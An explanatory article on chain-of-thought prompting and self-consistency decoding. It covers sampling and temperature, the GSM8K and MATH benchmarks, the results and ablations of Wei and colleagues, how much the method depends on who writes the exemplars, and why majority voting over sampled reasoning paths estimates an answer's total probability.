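# Chain-of-thought and self-consistency prompting: how sampled reasoning paths are combined, and how far the method depends on hand-written examples

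## Prompts, sampling and written-out reasoning before 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to work through a problem in steps. The user puts a few solved questions, with their working written out in ordinary language, before a new question, and the model then writes steps and an answer for the new one. Self-consistency extends this by having the model write many separate solutions to the same question and choosing the most common final answer. Researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022 and self-consistency in March. Neither technique changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Much of the later research concerns whether people have to write the examples by hand and when a vote among answers beats a single attempt.

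### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the average token of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, at about 0.7 of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule chooses one token, the token joins the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. For a prompt x (the text that the user supplies) and a continuation y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the probability of the whole continuation is therefore a product:

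P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens, so she now has", and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. The table gives invented probabilities for them under several decoding rules.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 2 | Top-k (k = 2, temperature 1) | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
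| 12 | 50% | 59% | 38% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 7 | 30% | 28% | 29% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| some | 5% | 2% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "12" in every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A T of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and sampling then writes "7", the sum instead of the product, in about three runs out of ten. A T below 1 makes the most probable token even more likely, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why papers often call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their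 probabilities, and draws from them.

An early draw matters because the model conditions all later text on it. Once "7" is in the text, the next steps are likely to calculate with seven pens. Greedy decoding avoids the unlucky draw by always taking the most probable next token. But it chooses each token without considering later ones, so it may not produce the most probable text, and even the most probable text may be incorrect.

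A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and a question. A few-shot prompt also contains exemplars, which are solved questions for the model to imitate. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such exemplars as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 exemplars, as many as would fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens. In fine-tuning, developers instead change the model's parameters by training it further on examples of a task, typically thousands of them.

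The effect of exemplars varied between tasks. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% with no exemplars to 41.5% in the few-shot setting. On TriviaQA, also factual, it rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of WebQuestions was unfamiliar to the model. The role of format was clearer on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. The few-shot prompt used a fill-in-the-blank format, from which the model could infer that the answer was exactly one word, and accuracy rose from 76.2% with no exemplars to 86.4%. With a single exemplar in that format, accuracy was only 72.5%. Exemplars therefore work partly by showing the model what an answer should look like, which is separate from teaching it how to find one.

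### The recurring tests

Three of the tests that recur in this literature require the solver to produce an answer rather than choose one from a list. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and have numerical answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Its answers include fractions, polynomials and matrices as well as plain numbers, so a grading program needs rules, such as that 0.5 equals 1/2, to tell whether two answers agree. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour contest of 15 questions. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999 (Mathematical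 Association of America, 2008), which makes guessing "almost futile", according to Art of Problem Solving's reference page for contestants, *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*.

The other three have fixed answer options. StrategyQA, from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), has 2,780 yes/no questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. To answer the question in the title, one has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to college mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues ended the prompt with "Answer:" and counted whichever of A, B, C and D was the most probable next token as GPT-3's answer. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions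 in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

The answer format affects voting because a right answer reached by a minority of samples can still win if the wrong answers differ. If four of ten sampled solutions to a GSM8K problem are right, the six wrong ones may end in six different numbers, and the right answer wins with four votes. On a StrategyQA question, which has only one wrong answer, the same split means the right answer loses six to four. MMLU and GPQA Diamond fall in between, with three wrong options for the errors to spread over. Fixed options also make it easier to be right by luck, since a chain of steps that ends in a blind guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time with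 four options.

Wrong answers may differ from one another or agree. Cobbe and colleagues print sample solutions to a problem about the weight of some school books, where the correct answer is 17 pounds, and three of them give 13, 15 and 25. In another problem, a buyer spends $27,000 across three schools at $500 per hundred books. The correct answer is 1,800 books per school, but two of the four solutions give 18 because both treat $500 as the price of a single book. These samples don't show how common each pattern is, because they come from different models and the researchers picked them partly for diversity. But they do show that a shared misreading can give the same wrong answer more than one vote.

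### Training models to show their working

Before 2022, developers who wanted a model to show its steps mostly trained it to do so. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) assembled algebra problems, each with five answer options and a rationale, a written explanation that leads to the answer. They took 34,202 problems from practice material for exams such as the GMAT and GRE, and crowd workers wrote 70,318 more based on them. After the researchers set aside test questions and removed near copies of them, 100,949 problems remained for training. Their rationales averaged about 106 tokens, for a total of more than ten million tokens of human-written explanation.

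Their model produced a rationale through a hidden program. Some instructions in the program wrote a word, while others did arithmetic, such as counting the ways to draw 2 cards from 52, and stored or printed the result. Nobody had written these programs down, so training had to search for instructions that could produce the next token of the human rationale. The rationale made this search feasible because moving from one line of working to the next takes only one or two operations, while going straight from the question to the final answer may take a long string of them. The model reached 36.4% on 250 test questions, while the baseline sequence models stayed at about 20%, which is chance. The sampling error with so few questions is about three percentage points, so the gain is real. However, the problems the model solved were generally simple and needed one or two operations.

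Cobbe and colleagues used fewer solutions but checked them more carefully. Contractors wrote the GSM8K problems and their solutions in natural language, including 7,500 for training, and other contractors solved every problem again to find mistakes. A 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on full solutions scored 20.6%, compared with 5.2% for one fine-tuned to give only the answer. Even so, by the team's own naive extrapolation, reaching 80% through fine-tuning would have required a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3.

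Their remedy was a verifier, a second model trained to predict whether a candidate solution is right. They first fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training set. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.7, and a program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without further human writing, but included some false positives because flawed reasoning occasionally led to the right number. They trained the verifier on these labels. For each new problem, they again sampled 100 solutions from the generator, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

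In that work, the team tracked coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts was right. Coverage fell sharply when fine-tuning went on too long, because the model grew overconfident and its attempts became too alike. Drawing more samples helped only up to about 400 per problem. The team suggests that beyond that point, the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Taking a vote on the final answer among the top-ranked solutions improved results further, and with 100 samples the best number of voters was three to five. Voting was thus first used to supplement a trained verifier, and became an alternative to one only in 2022.

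In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering, and mostly used programs rather than people to produce the example steps. For long addition, they used 100,000 generated examples that spelled out each digit and carry. Models above a certain size learned to add this way and had some success with numbers longer than any in training, whereas models without the scratchpad failed at every size tested. For polynomials, they trained on 10,000 generated problems, and the scratchpad raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. With prompting alone, four exemplars with steps raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. This is very close to chain-of-thought prompting, except that the steps were in algebraic notation instead of sentences.

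Predicting the output of Python programs required human-written code, but the Python interpreter could supply the steps by running it. Programs can generate steps with little human effort, but only for tasks that a program can already carry out. With 374 human-written training tasks, the scratchpad model executed 5.1% of test tasks correctly, compared with 10.3% for a model that answered directly. The scratchpad model improved with more training data. Adding 17,000 programs that the language model itself had written raised its score to 17.3%, and adding a further 670,904 traces from people's submissions to coding problems, plus about nine million single-line examples, raised it to 26.6%.

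Nye and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the extra information in training. They retrained a model that had learned addition with a scratchpad to answer directly, and found that the earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. The model apparently has to write out the steps when it answers. As a next step, they proposed dropping the demonstrations and using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, so that the model would work out for itself how to use the scratchpad. The proposal anticipated today's reasoning-trained models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning without any demonstration in the prompt.

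On MATH, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models that wrote out a solution before answering did worse than models that answered at once. All the models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and the most likely explanation is that their written steps were too often wrong to help. Training on full solutions to the 7,500 training problems did raise accuracy, by a tenth in relative terms.

### The position in late 2021

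Ordinary few-shot prompting, in which each exemplar gives only a question and its answer, worked badly on problems that took several steps. In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80.2% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. It scored 21.3% on expressions that combine three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5). On MATH, few-shot GPT-3 scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues, testing GPT-3 for MMLU, found that it could expand the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Using larger models was not an obvious solution, because few-shot performance on reasoning tasks often improved little with size, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

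Training on written solutions worked better but took far more work, because good rationales are much harder to produce than plain pairs of questions and answers. Cobbe and colleagues criticized the 2017 algebra data for repeated templates and poor quality control, and reported that around 30% of a later, corrected subset still contained inconsistencies. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add that a model trained on one such dataset is tied to its domain and may learn quirks of the data instead of reasoning. Each new kind of problem would have needed another collection of solutions. Wei and colleagues instead put the written steps in the prompt, using eight exemplars in place of thousands of training solutions.

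## Hand-written reasoning examples in the prompt (January 2022)

### The format of the prompt

Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought between the question and the answer in each example of an ordinary few-shot prompt. In their standard illustration, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three more, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary example gives only "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought example puts these steps before the same sentence: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

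A new question follows for the model to answer: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? After the ordinary exemplar, the model answered 27. After the exemplar with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

The model does nothing here except continue the text, but the exemplars make "steps, then answer" the likely way to continue it. Write E for the exemplars, x for the new question, c for the chain of thought and y for the answer. Then

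P(c, y | E, x) = P(c | E, x) × P(y | E, x, c)

A chain lets the model compute the probabilities for y with its own steps already in the text, instead of getting from x to y at once as it must with an ordinary prompt. In the cafeteria problem, the last calculation is only 3 + 6, because the model has already written down the 3. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each question got one chain and one answer.

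The tennis-ball problem was only an illustration. The prompt used for the math scores contained eight other exemplars, about trees, cars, chocolates, lollipops, toys, computers, golf balls and bagels. One author wrote the chains and did not tune them by trial and error. The problems are easy, and none needs more than two arithmetic operations. In one of the harder ones, a server room has nine computers and gains five more each day from Monday to Thursday. The same eight exemplars preceded every free-form math question, whichever test it came from. Only the multiple-choice algebra problems from Ling and colleagues had their own set of four exemplars.

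Other kinds of task needed different exemplars. For StrategyQA, the authors took questions from the training data and wrote the chains themselves. One question was whether a pear would sink in water. In the chain for it, the density of a pear is about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than that of water, so the pear would float and the answer is no. Each new kind of task thus required only a handful of short written solutions, which the authors considered minimal work.

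An early version of the paper compares this with fine-tuning on the same model, Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. Both methods had a calculator for the arithmetic. With the eight exemplars, LaMDA solved 19.5% of the GSM8K test problems. Fine-tuning on the 2,261 training problems that need at most two operations gave 14.0%, and adding the three-operation problems, for a total of 4,080, gave 20.5%. For this model, then, prompting with eight examples did about as well as fine-tuning on roughly four thousand solved problems. Fine-tuning on the full training set of 7,473 did better, at 31.0%. Formatting may explain a small part of that last gap, because Wei and colleagues marked every answer without the words "The answer is" as wrong. The fine-tuned model ended its solutions in the expected format 98% of the time, compared with 80% for the prompted model.

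### Results by model size

The table gives GSM8K accuracy for three of the model families in the published experiments: Google's LaMDA, Google's larger successor to it, PaLM, and OpenAI's GPT-3 series, whose sizes the authors had to presume.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary exemplars | Exemplars with chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.4 billion | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
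| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 series | 0.35 billion | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 series | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 series | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 series | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.9% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

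Below about 10 billion parameters, chains of thought never helped and usually made the models perform worse. The small models imitated the form of the exemplars but wrote fluent, illogical steps that led to wrong answers. According to Wei and colleagues, the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters. They called it an emergent ability, meaning one that small models lack and large models have.

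The table fits that description only loosely. PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained less than 8 at more than twice the size. The early version of the paper also tested the original GPT-3 (davinci), whose results were comparable to those of the largest LaMDA. The later GPT-3 model in the table, presumably just as large as davinci, reached 46.9%. A model's training clearly mattered too, so parameter count is at best a rough guide to whether the examples will help.

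The previous best result on GSM8K was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier and a calculator. For a fair comparison, Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, also gave PaLM a calculator, which brought it to 58%, close to the 60% that children aged 9 to 12 had scored. PaLM's lead over GPT-3 was small, and it had three times as many parameters, but this was still a strong result for a prompt with eight solved problems.

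Gains depended heavily on how many steps a problem takes. MAWPS, an older collection of math word problems, separates one-step from multi-step questions. On the one-step questions, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without written reasoning, and the largest GPT-3 model fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with it. On the multi-step questions, written reasoning raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. A model that can already solve a problem directly gains little from writing out the steps, and each extra sentence can introduce an error.

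Outside mathematics, the results were more mixed. Wei and Zhou describe the improvements on StrategyQA, another commonsense test and questions about dates as small. The largest gain in this group came on a test of whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as one in which a soccer player catches a pass in American football. PaLM reached 95%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. Wei and colleagues also made up puzzles that are trivial for people, such as joining the last letters of a first name and a surname. LaMDA 137B's score on that puzzle rose from 5.8% to 77.5%. They point out that the exemplars for such puzzles already contain the whole procedure, so the model only has to repeat it with new names. They therefore also tried inputs longer than those in the exemplars.

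From these results, the authors expect the method to help most when three conditions hold: the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve is flat, meaning that larger models do barely better than smaller ones with ordinary exemplars. A flat curve is a useful early sign because anyone can check for it before writing any chains, but it isn't strictly required. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, ordinary prompting already improved steeply with size, and chains still raised PaLM 540B from 69.4% to 79.0%.

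These scores are out of date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which tracks the best scores on major tests from 2020 to 2025, includes GSM8K among the tests on which leading models passed 90%. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) finds that at least one family of models has reached 80% on nearly every reasoning test released before 2025. The comparisons between prompts are still informative about the models of 2022, but the scores themselves are no guide to what a current model can do.

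### Equations, dots and reasoning after the answer

A chain of thought sets up the equation, gives the model more tokens to compute with, and may help it access relevant knowledge. Any of these could have produced the gain without the step-by-step reasoning. Wei and colleagues therefore ran three ablations, using control prompts that each keep one of these features and remove the rest. All the published GSM8K figures below are for LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% with ordinary exemplars and 14.3% with chains of thought.

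In the equation-only prompt, the model writes just the equation before the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4%, so the equation alone does not account for the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The authors think these problems are too complicated in meaning to turn directly into an equation, and that the sentences in a chain of thought help the model work out what to calculate.

That explanation is incomplete, because LaMDA was also very bad at arithmetic. According to the early version of the paper, it got 83% of single operations right, 36% of expressions with two operations and 9.5% of those with three. A chain breaks a long expression into single operations, while a bare equation may leave the model to evaluate everything at once. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues used a calculator with both prompts. The equation-only score rose from 5.7% to 15.2% and the chain-of-thought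 score from 14.8% to 19.5%, so the gap shrank from about nine points to about four. More than half of the advantage of sentences over equations thus came from arithmetic. The gap that remained with a calculator was larger on the multi-step part of MAWPS, where chains reached 55.4% and equations 29.9%.

In the same early experiments, without a calculator, the equation-only prompt scored 78.4% on one-step problems, slightly above the 76.0% for full chains. When the equation follows directly from the wording of the question, writing out the reasoning in sentences adds little.

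The dots prompt tests whether extra tokens help by themselves. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer output gives it more computation before it answers. With this prompt, the model writes one dot for each character in the required equation, then the answer. LaMDA scored 6.4%, about the same as with ordinary exemplars, so the extra length alone did not help it.

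The test is weaker than it looks, however, because the dots didn't match the length of what they replaced. An equation has far fewer characters than a chain in full sentences. A model may also fail to benefit from dots because it never learned to use them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also gained nothing from such filler on common tests, but warns against assuming the same of larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) supports that warning. On a task that requires recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots between question and answer raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting numbers raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Some later models can therefore do useful computation while processing meaningless tokens, although the gains are modest and LaMDA showed none.

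The remaining control puts the reasoning after the answer. The exemplars contain the same sentences, but the model now has to answer first and explain afterwards. Accuracy was 6.1%, so little of the benefit remained, which suggests that the sentences don't help mainly by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. Reading worked solutions was not enough for LaMDA, which had to write its own before answering. This agrees with what Nye and colleagues had found when they took the scratchpad away from a model trained to use one.

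The early version repeats the three tests on PaLM 540B, where chains of thought raised the score much more, from 17.9% with ordinary exemplars to 56.5%. The equation-only prompt scored 21.7%, the dots 17.7%, and reasoning after the answer 18.0%. Since the same pattern appears in a much stronger model, it is unlikely that LaMDA's low scores hid an effect of these three prompts.

The controls show that the gain on GSM8K required steps written in words before the answer. They don't show which properties of the example steps the model uses, because every chain in every prompt was meant to be correct and relevant. They also don't explain why intermediate text helps such a model.

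### How much depends on the writer

Few-shot prompting already had a reputation for inconsistent results. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changing only the order of the examples could move GPT-3's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. If chain-of-thought prompting were equally sensitive to its examples, the main results might reflect one author's lucky choice of words.

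To find out, two other authors, B and C, wrote their own chains for the eight math questions that the original writer, A, had used. A also wrote a terser set. The team then drew three sets of eight exemplars at random from the contractors' problems in the GSM8K training data, using only short problems with at most two steps. The table shows LaMDA 137B's accuracy with each set. It also includes results for a coin-flip task that all three authors wrote examples for. In this task, a coin starts heads up, two people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to decide whether it is still heads up.

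| Source of the exemplars | GSM8K | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exemplars, no chains | 6.5% | about 50% |
| Author A | 14.3% | 99.6% |
| Author B | 15.5% | 77.5% |
| Author C | 17.6% | 71.4% |
| Author A, terse style | 11.1% | not tested |
| GSM8K contractors, three random sets | 12.6%, 12.7%, 12.6% | not tested |

Every set beat the ordinary exemplars by a wide margin, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on a particular linguistic style. That is right about whether there is a gain, but the size of the gain varied between sets. On GSM8K, with the same model and the same eight questions, author C's chains raised the score by about 11 points and the terse ones by under 5. The test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about one percentage point, and the difference between the two gains is too large to be noise.

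One possible reason is how the chains are written. In one exemplar, Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mother and father. Author A adds up the presents first and then computes 5 + 4. Author C goes through the events one at a time, from five toys to seven and from seven to nine. Author C also tends to give the reason for a step, for example that the difference between two counts of trees must be the number planted. The terse style merges steps into as few words as possible. The terse chains did slightly better than the originals on SVAMP and two other sets of easier problems, so fuller explanations do not always work better. Three writers and eight questions are too few to tell which feature made the difference.

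The contractors' exemplars are the most reassuring part of the comparison. The contractors knew nothing about chain-of-thought prompting, whereas A, B and C knew what their examples were supposed to achieve. But three random draws of the contractors' exemplars scored within two points of the ones A wrote for the purpose. They did no better than A's, even though they came from the same collection as the test questions, which one might expect to be an advantage.

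On the coin-flip task, the choice of writer mattered far more. With Author A's examples, the model answered almost perfectly, but with B's or C's it got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. All three results were well above the 50% expected from guessing. Still, someone who had only C's prompt would have judged the model unreliable at a task it could do nearly every time with A's prompt. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

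Reversing a list of five objects was harder still to prompt for. Two of the authors tried their best and could not write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. In the prompt printed in the early version, each exemplar numbers the objects ("First is cigar. Second is umbrella") and then lists them from the fifth to the first, so the model can count down by number. The early version presented list reversal as one of its main tasks and mentioned in a caption that this prompt, unlike the others, had needed some engineering. The final version no longer counts the task among its main results, but its appendix describes the two failed attempts.

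A prompt that works well with one model also doesn't always work well with another. In early experiments, LaMDA 137B scored 77.7% with the examples for joining last letters. The original GPT-3 scored only 28.4% with the same examples, although it is somewhat larger, and a newer version scored 55.8%. By contrast, shuffling the examples changed LaMDA's math scores little, and the advantage over ordinary prompting held for different numbers of examples. Eight was chosen because that many fitted into LaMDA's 1,024-token input.

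The hand-written examples did not have to be flawless. One of the examples for date questions correctly identifies today as 30 December 2014 but gives the date a week later as 5 January 2015, which is a day too early. PaLM still did better on date questions with these examples than with ordinary ones.

The method thus depended only mildly on hand-written examples for grade-school mathematics, where nearly any sensible solution worked, but heavily for some artificial puzzles. Nobody could know in advance which of the two a new task would resemble, so later researchers had a reason to have models choose or write the examples, or to do without them.

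### Reading the chains by hand

A correct final answer does not prove that the steps were correct, so Wei and colleagues read the chains of thought for 50 randomly chosen GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B had answered correctly. Nearly all were sound in both logic and arithmetic. The main text of the published paper reports that two of the 50 reached the right answer by coincidence, but its appendix reports only one, as do the main text and appendix of the early version. The discrepancy hardly matters statistically, because with so small a sample either count is compatible with a true rate of around one in ten.

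In the paper's example of a lucky answer, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go inside to eat, and the question is how many are left. The model worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went inside, then answered 12 without subtracting. The answer was correct only because the three groups happen to be equal.

The reading was fairly lenient. In one chain that the early version prints as correct, the question was how many of 40 pieces of pie the guests had eaten if 14 remained. The model wrote that the guests ate 14 and that 26 were left, which reverses the two numbers, but its final answer of 26 was right. A stricter reader might have counted that as luck too. Correct answers to yes/no questions are much weaker evidence of correct steps, because lucky guesses are far more common.

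The authors also read 50 chains that had led to wrong answers, and sorted them by what it would take to repair them.

| What was wrong | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 worked out as 300 instead of 600 |
| A wrong number put into a correct plan | 16% | 15 hours a week multiplied by the wage of $30 instead of by 50 weeks |
| One step missing | 22% | The length of a second recipe given as the length of both together |
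| Larger errors of understanding or coherence | 54% | A total of 110 coins treated as if it were the number of gold coins |

Wei and colleagues describe the 46% of errors in the first three rows as almost correct. If the sample is typical, these near misses made up close to 40% of all GSM8K questions, almost three times the share the model got right. Adding a calculator provides a partial check on the error shares. If 8% of the errors were purely arithmetical, a calculator should fix about that proportion. In the early experiments it raised accuracy from 14.8% to 19.5%, fixing between 5% and 6% of the errors, which is a reasonable match for a category with only four cases.

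The missing step in an "almost correct" chain is sometimes the one that makes the problem hard, so the label does not mean that the model nearly understood all of these problems. Larger models did fix many such omissions, however. In a similar analysis of 45 errors by PaLM 62B, PaLM 540B fixed 12 of the 18 chains with a missing step, but only 6 of the 20 with an error of understanding.

With greedy decoding, the model wrote only one chain of reasoning per question. If it dropped a step or miscopied a number, there was no other attempt to compare with the wrong answer.

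## Sampling many reasoning paths and voting on the answer (March 2022)

Two months later, much of the same Google team published *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). They kept the prompt and changed only the decoding, giving the model more attempts at each question.

### The procedure

1. Put exemplars with chains of thought before the new question, as in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.
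2. Sample m reasoning paths from the model, independently of one another, at a temperature above zero. A reasoning path is one chain of thought together with the answer it reaches.
3. Extract the final answer from each path. Call these answers a₁, a₂, …, aₘ.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if path i ended in the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes.

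The program extracts each answer by finding the words "The answer is" and taking the first number after them for arithmetic, or the whole string after them for commonsense questions. This works because every exemplar ends with a sentence in that form and the model usually copies it. In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues break ties in favor of the answer that came first. Voting can therefore help only with three or more samples, because with two the program always returns the first sample's answer.

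In one of the paper's examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bicycle trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B computed 60 − 20 = 40 and left out the last 15 miles. In one sampled path, it computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The paper prints only these two samples, so the tally of ten below is invented.

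| Final answer | Votes (invented) | How a path gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | It accounts for both stops |
| 40 | 3 | It forgets the 15 miles after the second stop |
| 45 | 2 | It gives the position of the second stop |

Self-consistency returns 25. People usually call this a majority vote, although the winning answer often gets half the votes or fewer. The share of paths that reach the winning answer, here 50%, is called the agreement. Wang and colleagues found that agreement is higher on questions the model gets right.

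The method relies on the hypothesis that correct reasoning paths lead to the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. The early version of the paper illustrates this with a GSM8K problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. LaMDA's greedy answer was $14 because it counted the seven eggs she uses instead of the nine she sells. Of the five sampled paths, three reached the correct answer of $18, one repeated the $14 mistake, and one miscalculated 16 − 4 − 3 as 13 and reached $26.

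Several sampled paths can reach the same correct answer through false reasoning. When PaLM was asked in which month Florida has the most sunlight energy available, its greedy chain gave December, on the grounds that the Earth is closest to the Sun then. Two sampled paths gave the correct answer, June. One was based on the claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun on June 21, and the other on the claim that Florida is closer to the Sun in June. Both claims are false, while the premise behind the wrong answer is nearly true. The vote counts only final answers, so a path with false reasoning and a correct answer counts as much as one with sound reasoning.

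### Adding up the paths to each answer

Greedy decoding aims at a probable text, but the user wants a probable answer, and many different texts can end in the same answer. The slides of a lecture by one of the paper's authors, Zhou (2024), in *LLM Reasoning*, give this mismatch as the motivation for self-consistency. With exemplars E, question x and chain of thought c as before, the total probability of an answer a is a sum over every chain that could lead to it:

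P(a | E, x) = Σ_c P(c, a | E, x)

Statisticians call this marginalizing over c. The chain is needed to reach an answer, but once the sum is done it no longer matters which chain it was. Suppose that the model can write only five paths for the bicycle question, with these invented probabilities:

| Path | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 − 20 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 60 − 20 − 15 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 | 0.20 | 25 |
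| 20 + 15 = 35, then 60 − 35 | 0.15 | 25 |
| 60 − 15 | 0.15 | 45 |

The most likely single path leads to 40. But the three paths to 25 have a total probability of 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55, compared with 0.30 for 40, so 25 is the most likely answer.

A real model can write too many chains to list, and each has a tiny probability. Sampling avoids the need to list them or calculate their probabilities. The model draws each path in proportion to its probability, so each sample has a 0.55 chance of ending in 25. Out of forty samples, the answer 25 will get about 22 votes, the answer 40 about 12, and the answer 45 about 6. An answer's share of the votes therefore estimates its total probability. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimator, which approximates a quantity by random sampling.

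The same rule also follows from an older method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the output with the lowest expected loss when compared with other outputs the model might have produced. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) shows that self-consistency is the special case in which the loss is 0 if two outputs reach the same final answer, even by different reasoning, and 1 if they don't. The most common answer then has the lowest expected loss.

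With few samples, luck can still decide the vote. In the invented example, 25 wins outright in about 74% of votes with ten samples and about 95% with 40. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general guarantee. Let γ be the lead of the most probable answer over the next one, n the number of possible answers and m the number of samples. The vote then returns the most probable answer with probability at least

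1 − (n − 1) e^(−mγ²/2)

Here γ is 0.25 and n is 3, so 100 samples guarantee a success rate of at least 91%, and the true rate is higher. Because γ is squared, a lead one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many samples for the same guarantee. More samples make the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, or mode, but that answer may be wrong.

The mode also depends on the sampling settings, because temperature and top-k change the probabilities that the vote adds up. Suppose the model commits to one of the five paths with its first token. At a temperature of 0.5, the answer 25 still leads 40, but only by 48% to 42%. At 0.4, 40 moves ahead by 48% to 43%, because a low temperature favors the single most likely path, which leads to 40. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would also make 40 win, since it would remove two of the three paths to 25. In a real model, these settings act on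 every token, so their effect is harder to predict, but votes at different temperatures still estimate slightly different quantities.

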